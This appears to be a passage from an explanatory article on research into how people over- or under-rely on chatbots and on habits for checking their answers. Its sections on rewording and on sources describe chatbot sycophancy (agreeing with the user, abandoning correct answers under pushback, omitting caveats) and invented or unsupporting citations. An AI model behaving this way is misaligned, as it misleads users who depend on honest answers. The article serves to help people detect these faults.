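In a second experiment, the researchers told another 126 people what was wrong with the scores and gave them the correct answers during practice. About three quarters now recognised the problem. With the overconfident AI, misuse fell from 41% to 32% on the researchers' measure, but disuse rose from 73% to 80%. The AI improved people's accuracy by 8 points, which was not significantly more than before.

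Participants lost trust in the AI's answers as well as its scores, although it was right exactly as often as the well-calibrated AI. They could instead have corrected the scores by subtracting about ten points. Li and colleagues ran the two experiments separately, so the comparison between them is not fully randomised, but participants seem to have learned that one part of the system was biased and lowered their trust in the rest.

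### Help that depends on how much the user trusts the AI

The same addition to a chatbot's answer can help one person and mislead another. People who trust the chatbot too little may need a reason to take its answer seriously, while those who trust it too much may need a reason to hesitate. In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason (2026) therefore gave people different help depending on how much they trusted the chatbot at the time.

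In one study, participants each solved 30 problems with advice from a simulated AI. Laypeople, in groups of 30, answered school science questions, and doctors, in groups of 20, diagnosed patients from written symptoms. After every problem, participants learned the correct answer and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10. This rating predicted how they responded to the AI's next piece of advice. Doctors accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses when their trust was high and 8% when it was lower. They rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses when their trust was low and 40% otherwise.

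When trust was below 5, some groups saw a short explanation supporting the AI's answer. This reduced under-reliance and made final decisions more accurate. When trust was above 8, other groups saw one or two reasons why the answer might be wrong, which reduced over-reliance. In both cases, the combined rate of under-reliance and over-reliance also fell. Showing these explanations on every problem worked less well, and showing supporting explanations every time made the doctors less accurate.

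The researchers also tried slowing people down on the science questions. When trust was high, a forced ten-second pause after the advice appeared helped, because it gave people time to find flaws. When trust was low, the researchers showed a message for ten seconds saying that the AI was thinking, although it was doing no extra work. This did not reduce under-reliance, because the wait gave people no new reason to accept the answer.

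A final experiment used a real language model, Llama 3.1, with two groups of 30 people. With adaptive explanations, people rejected 44% of right answers when their trust was low, down from 65%, and accepted 42% of wrong answers when their trust was high, down from 56%.

These groups were small, and chatbots don't normally ask users to rate their trust after every answer. When Srinivasan and Thomason tried to estimate trust from the record of right and wrong answers, their best method had a correlation of only about 0.5 with people's own ratings. They acknowledge that high trust is not a mistake if the chatbot is more accurate than the user. A company that could measure its users' trust might also use the information to persuade them.

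Users have some idea of how much they trust an answer, so they can try adjusting their questions accordingly. They can ask why the answer might be wrong if they are about to accept it, or ask for the evidence in its favour if they are about to dismiss it.

### Answering first and asking second

People often accept the answers they are given unless something reminds them to check. Yazan and colleagues describe an experiment in which people researched products with either a chatbot-style search tool or a traditional search engine. Those with the chatbot-style tool tended to accept its first answer, even on difficult tasks where their accuracy was low. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) suggests that people skip verification partly because their time and attention are limited, so a useful checking habit has to be quick and easy.

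Writing down an answer before asking the chatbot takes little effort and can expose errors on subjects that the user knows something about, because she can check the answers that differ from hers. Suppose she gets 60% of a set of yes-or-no questions right, the chatbot gets 80% right, and their errors are independent. They will disagree on 44 questions out of 100. The chatbot will be right on 32 of those, so she shouldn't simply keep her own answer. But it will be wrong on the other 12, which are 60% of its 20 errors, and she can find them with 44% of the effort of checking all 100 answers.

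The habit fails when she knows nothing about the subject, or when misleading news coverage has led both her and the chatbot to the same wrong answer.

Experiments only partly support answering a question yourself before seeing the chatbot's advice. Everyone in the study by Bo and colleagues answered first, yet those who saw plain advice still accepted 56% of wrong advice and rejected 34% of right advice. No group saw the advice immediately, so the experiment can't show how much answering first helped. More generally, *Is That Clear?* (2026) reports that measures to make people deliberate can reduce over-reliance, but people rate them less favourably. People may therefore not keep up the habit of answering first.

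### Testing a chatbot on questions with known answers

A user can also ask a chatbot questions whose answers she can check, either from her own field or from a test with an answer key. This can reveal that the chatbot is unreliable on a topic, or that it sounds equally sure whether it is right or wrong. Participants in earlier experiments failed to learn that an adviser was unreliable when they weren't told the correct answers.

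A few test questions can't establish much about a chatbot's accuracy. A chatbot that is wrong 10% of the time will answer ten questions in a row correctly about 35% of the time, and one that is wrong 25% of the time will do so about 6% of the time. The questions should also resemble the ones the user wants to ask, because a chatbot may do well on famous facts, which many people have written about, but fail on a local regulation.

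The closest evidence on this habit is the second experiment by Li and colleagues, which gave people ten practice questions with the correct answers. They became much better at noticing bad confidence scores but no better at using the AI. This kind of test can show how much to trust a chatbot on a topic, but not which of its later answers are wrong. It is most useful for deciding which topics to check.

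### Rewording the question and hiding one's own view

To check whether a chatbot is only agreeing with her, a user can start a new conversation and ask the question without revealing what she thinks. She might ask in one conversation whether coal has killed more people than nuclear power per unit of electricity, and in another whether nuclear power has killed more. If the chatbot says yes both times, at least one answer is wrong. Comparing answers this way can expose sycophancy, sensitivity to wording and some random mistakes. The earlier experiments support this method, because political identity and loaded terms changed the models' answers.

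*From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) lists several forms of sycophancy, and some are easier to detect than others. Open agreement should disappear when the user hides her view. A model may also express more confidence than the evidence supports because the user sounded certain, and asking a neutral question should help prevent this. But a model can also leave out an uncomfortable caveat, and the user may not notice the omission even if she compares its answers to the neutral and opinionated versions of her question.

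Another form is dropping a correct answer because the user objected, even without offering a new argument. That makes "Are you sure?" a poor test. If the chatbot changes its answer, the user learns that the answer is unstable but not which one is right, and she may reject the correct one.

A user can also instruct the chatbot not to defer to her. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) gives two such instructions. One asks the model to consider whether a claim is correct before agreeing, and a firmer one tells it not to change its answer merely because the user pushes back. Such an instruction may make a model less agreeable, but it can't supply facts the model lacks.

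Asking a chatbot the same question several times provides a rough confidence score. Srinivasan and Thomason had Llama answer each question ten times and used the share of answers that matched the most common one as its confidence score. They found this better calibrated than asking the model how sure it was. A user who gets three different answers in three new conversations has good reason to check them.

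Getting the same answer every time is weaker evidence, because the model will probably repeat a common misconception however she words the question.

### Asking for the best opposing case

Asking for the strongest case against an answer can bring out what the chatbot omitted, such as a second possible diagnosis or a drawback of rent control, so it is a useful complement to rewording. The best evidence for it comes from experiments in which counter-explanations reduced over-reliance among people whose trust was high. But those people didn't have to ask for the opposing case, and they solved problems with a fixed set of answers.

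A language model can argue well for almost anything, as experiments by Pradhan and colleagues and by Jones and colleagues showed, so a user who asks for the case against a correct answer may end up rejecting it. How convincing the argument sounds is little evidence of whether it is right. She would do better to look in the argument for a specific fact that would change the conclusion if true, and then check that fact.

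She also has to do some of the reasoning herself. *Is That Clear?* cites work in which people got better at recognising flawed claims when questions prompted them to reason about a model's answer. But *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025) found that people gained no lasting skill in judging new claims from conversations in which an AI corrected their false beliefs. If a chatbot gives her both the argument and the conclusion, it may improve her answer to one question without helping her judge later claims.

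### Checking one claim at its source

Checking the sources a chatbot cites can expose invented references, misquoted figures and claims that the sources don't support. If a source is based on its own evidence, such as a census or a laboratory test, it can also expose an error that every chatbot shares.

The experiment with Theta gives this habit its strongest support, but even there, most people who opened a source for a wrong answer still got the question wrong. A link alone doesn't show that an answer is right. Sohn, Hong and Park cite an estimate in *Verbalized Uncertainty and Citation Match in LLM Question Answering* that about a quarter of ChatGPT's citations do not support its answer. In their pilot study, people checked 70% of citations when the answer expressed doubt and 30% when it didn't, but this is weak evidence because the study had only six participants.

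She will usually learn more by checking the claim on which the conclusion depends than by checking one at random. If one claim in ten is wrong, a random check will miss the error nine times out of ten. In the answer about coal and nuclear power, the size of the difference depends heavily on whether the count of deaths includes air pollution, so she would check that. If the source doesn't contain the figure, she has reason to doubt the chatbot's other references in the same answer. Finding the figure there would confirm that claim but not the others.
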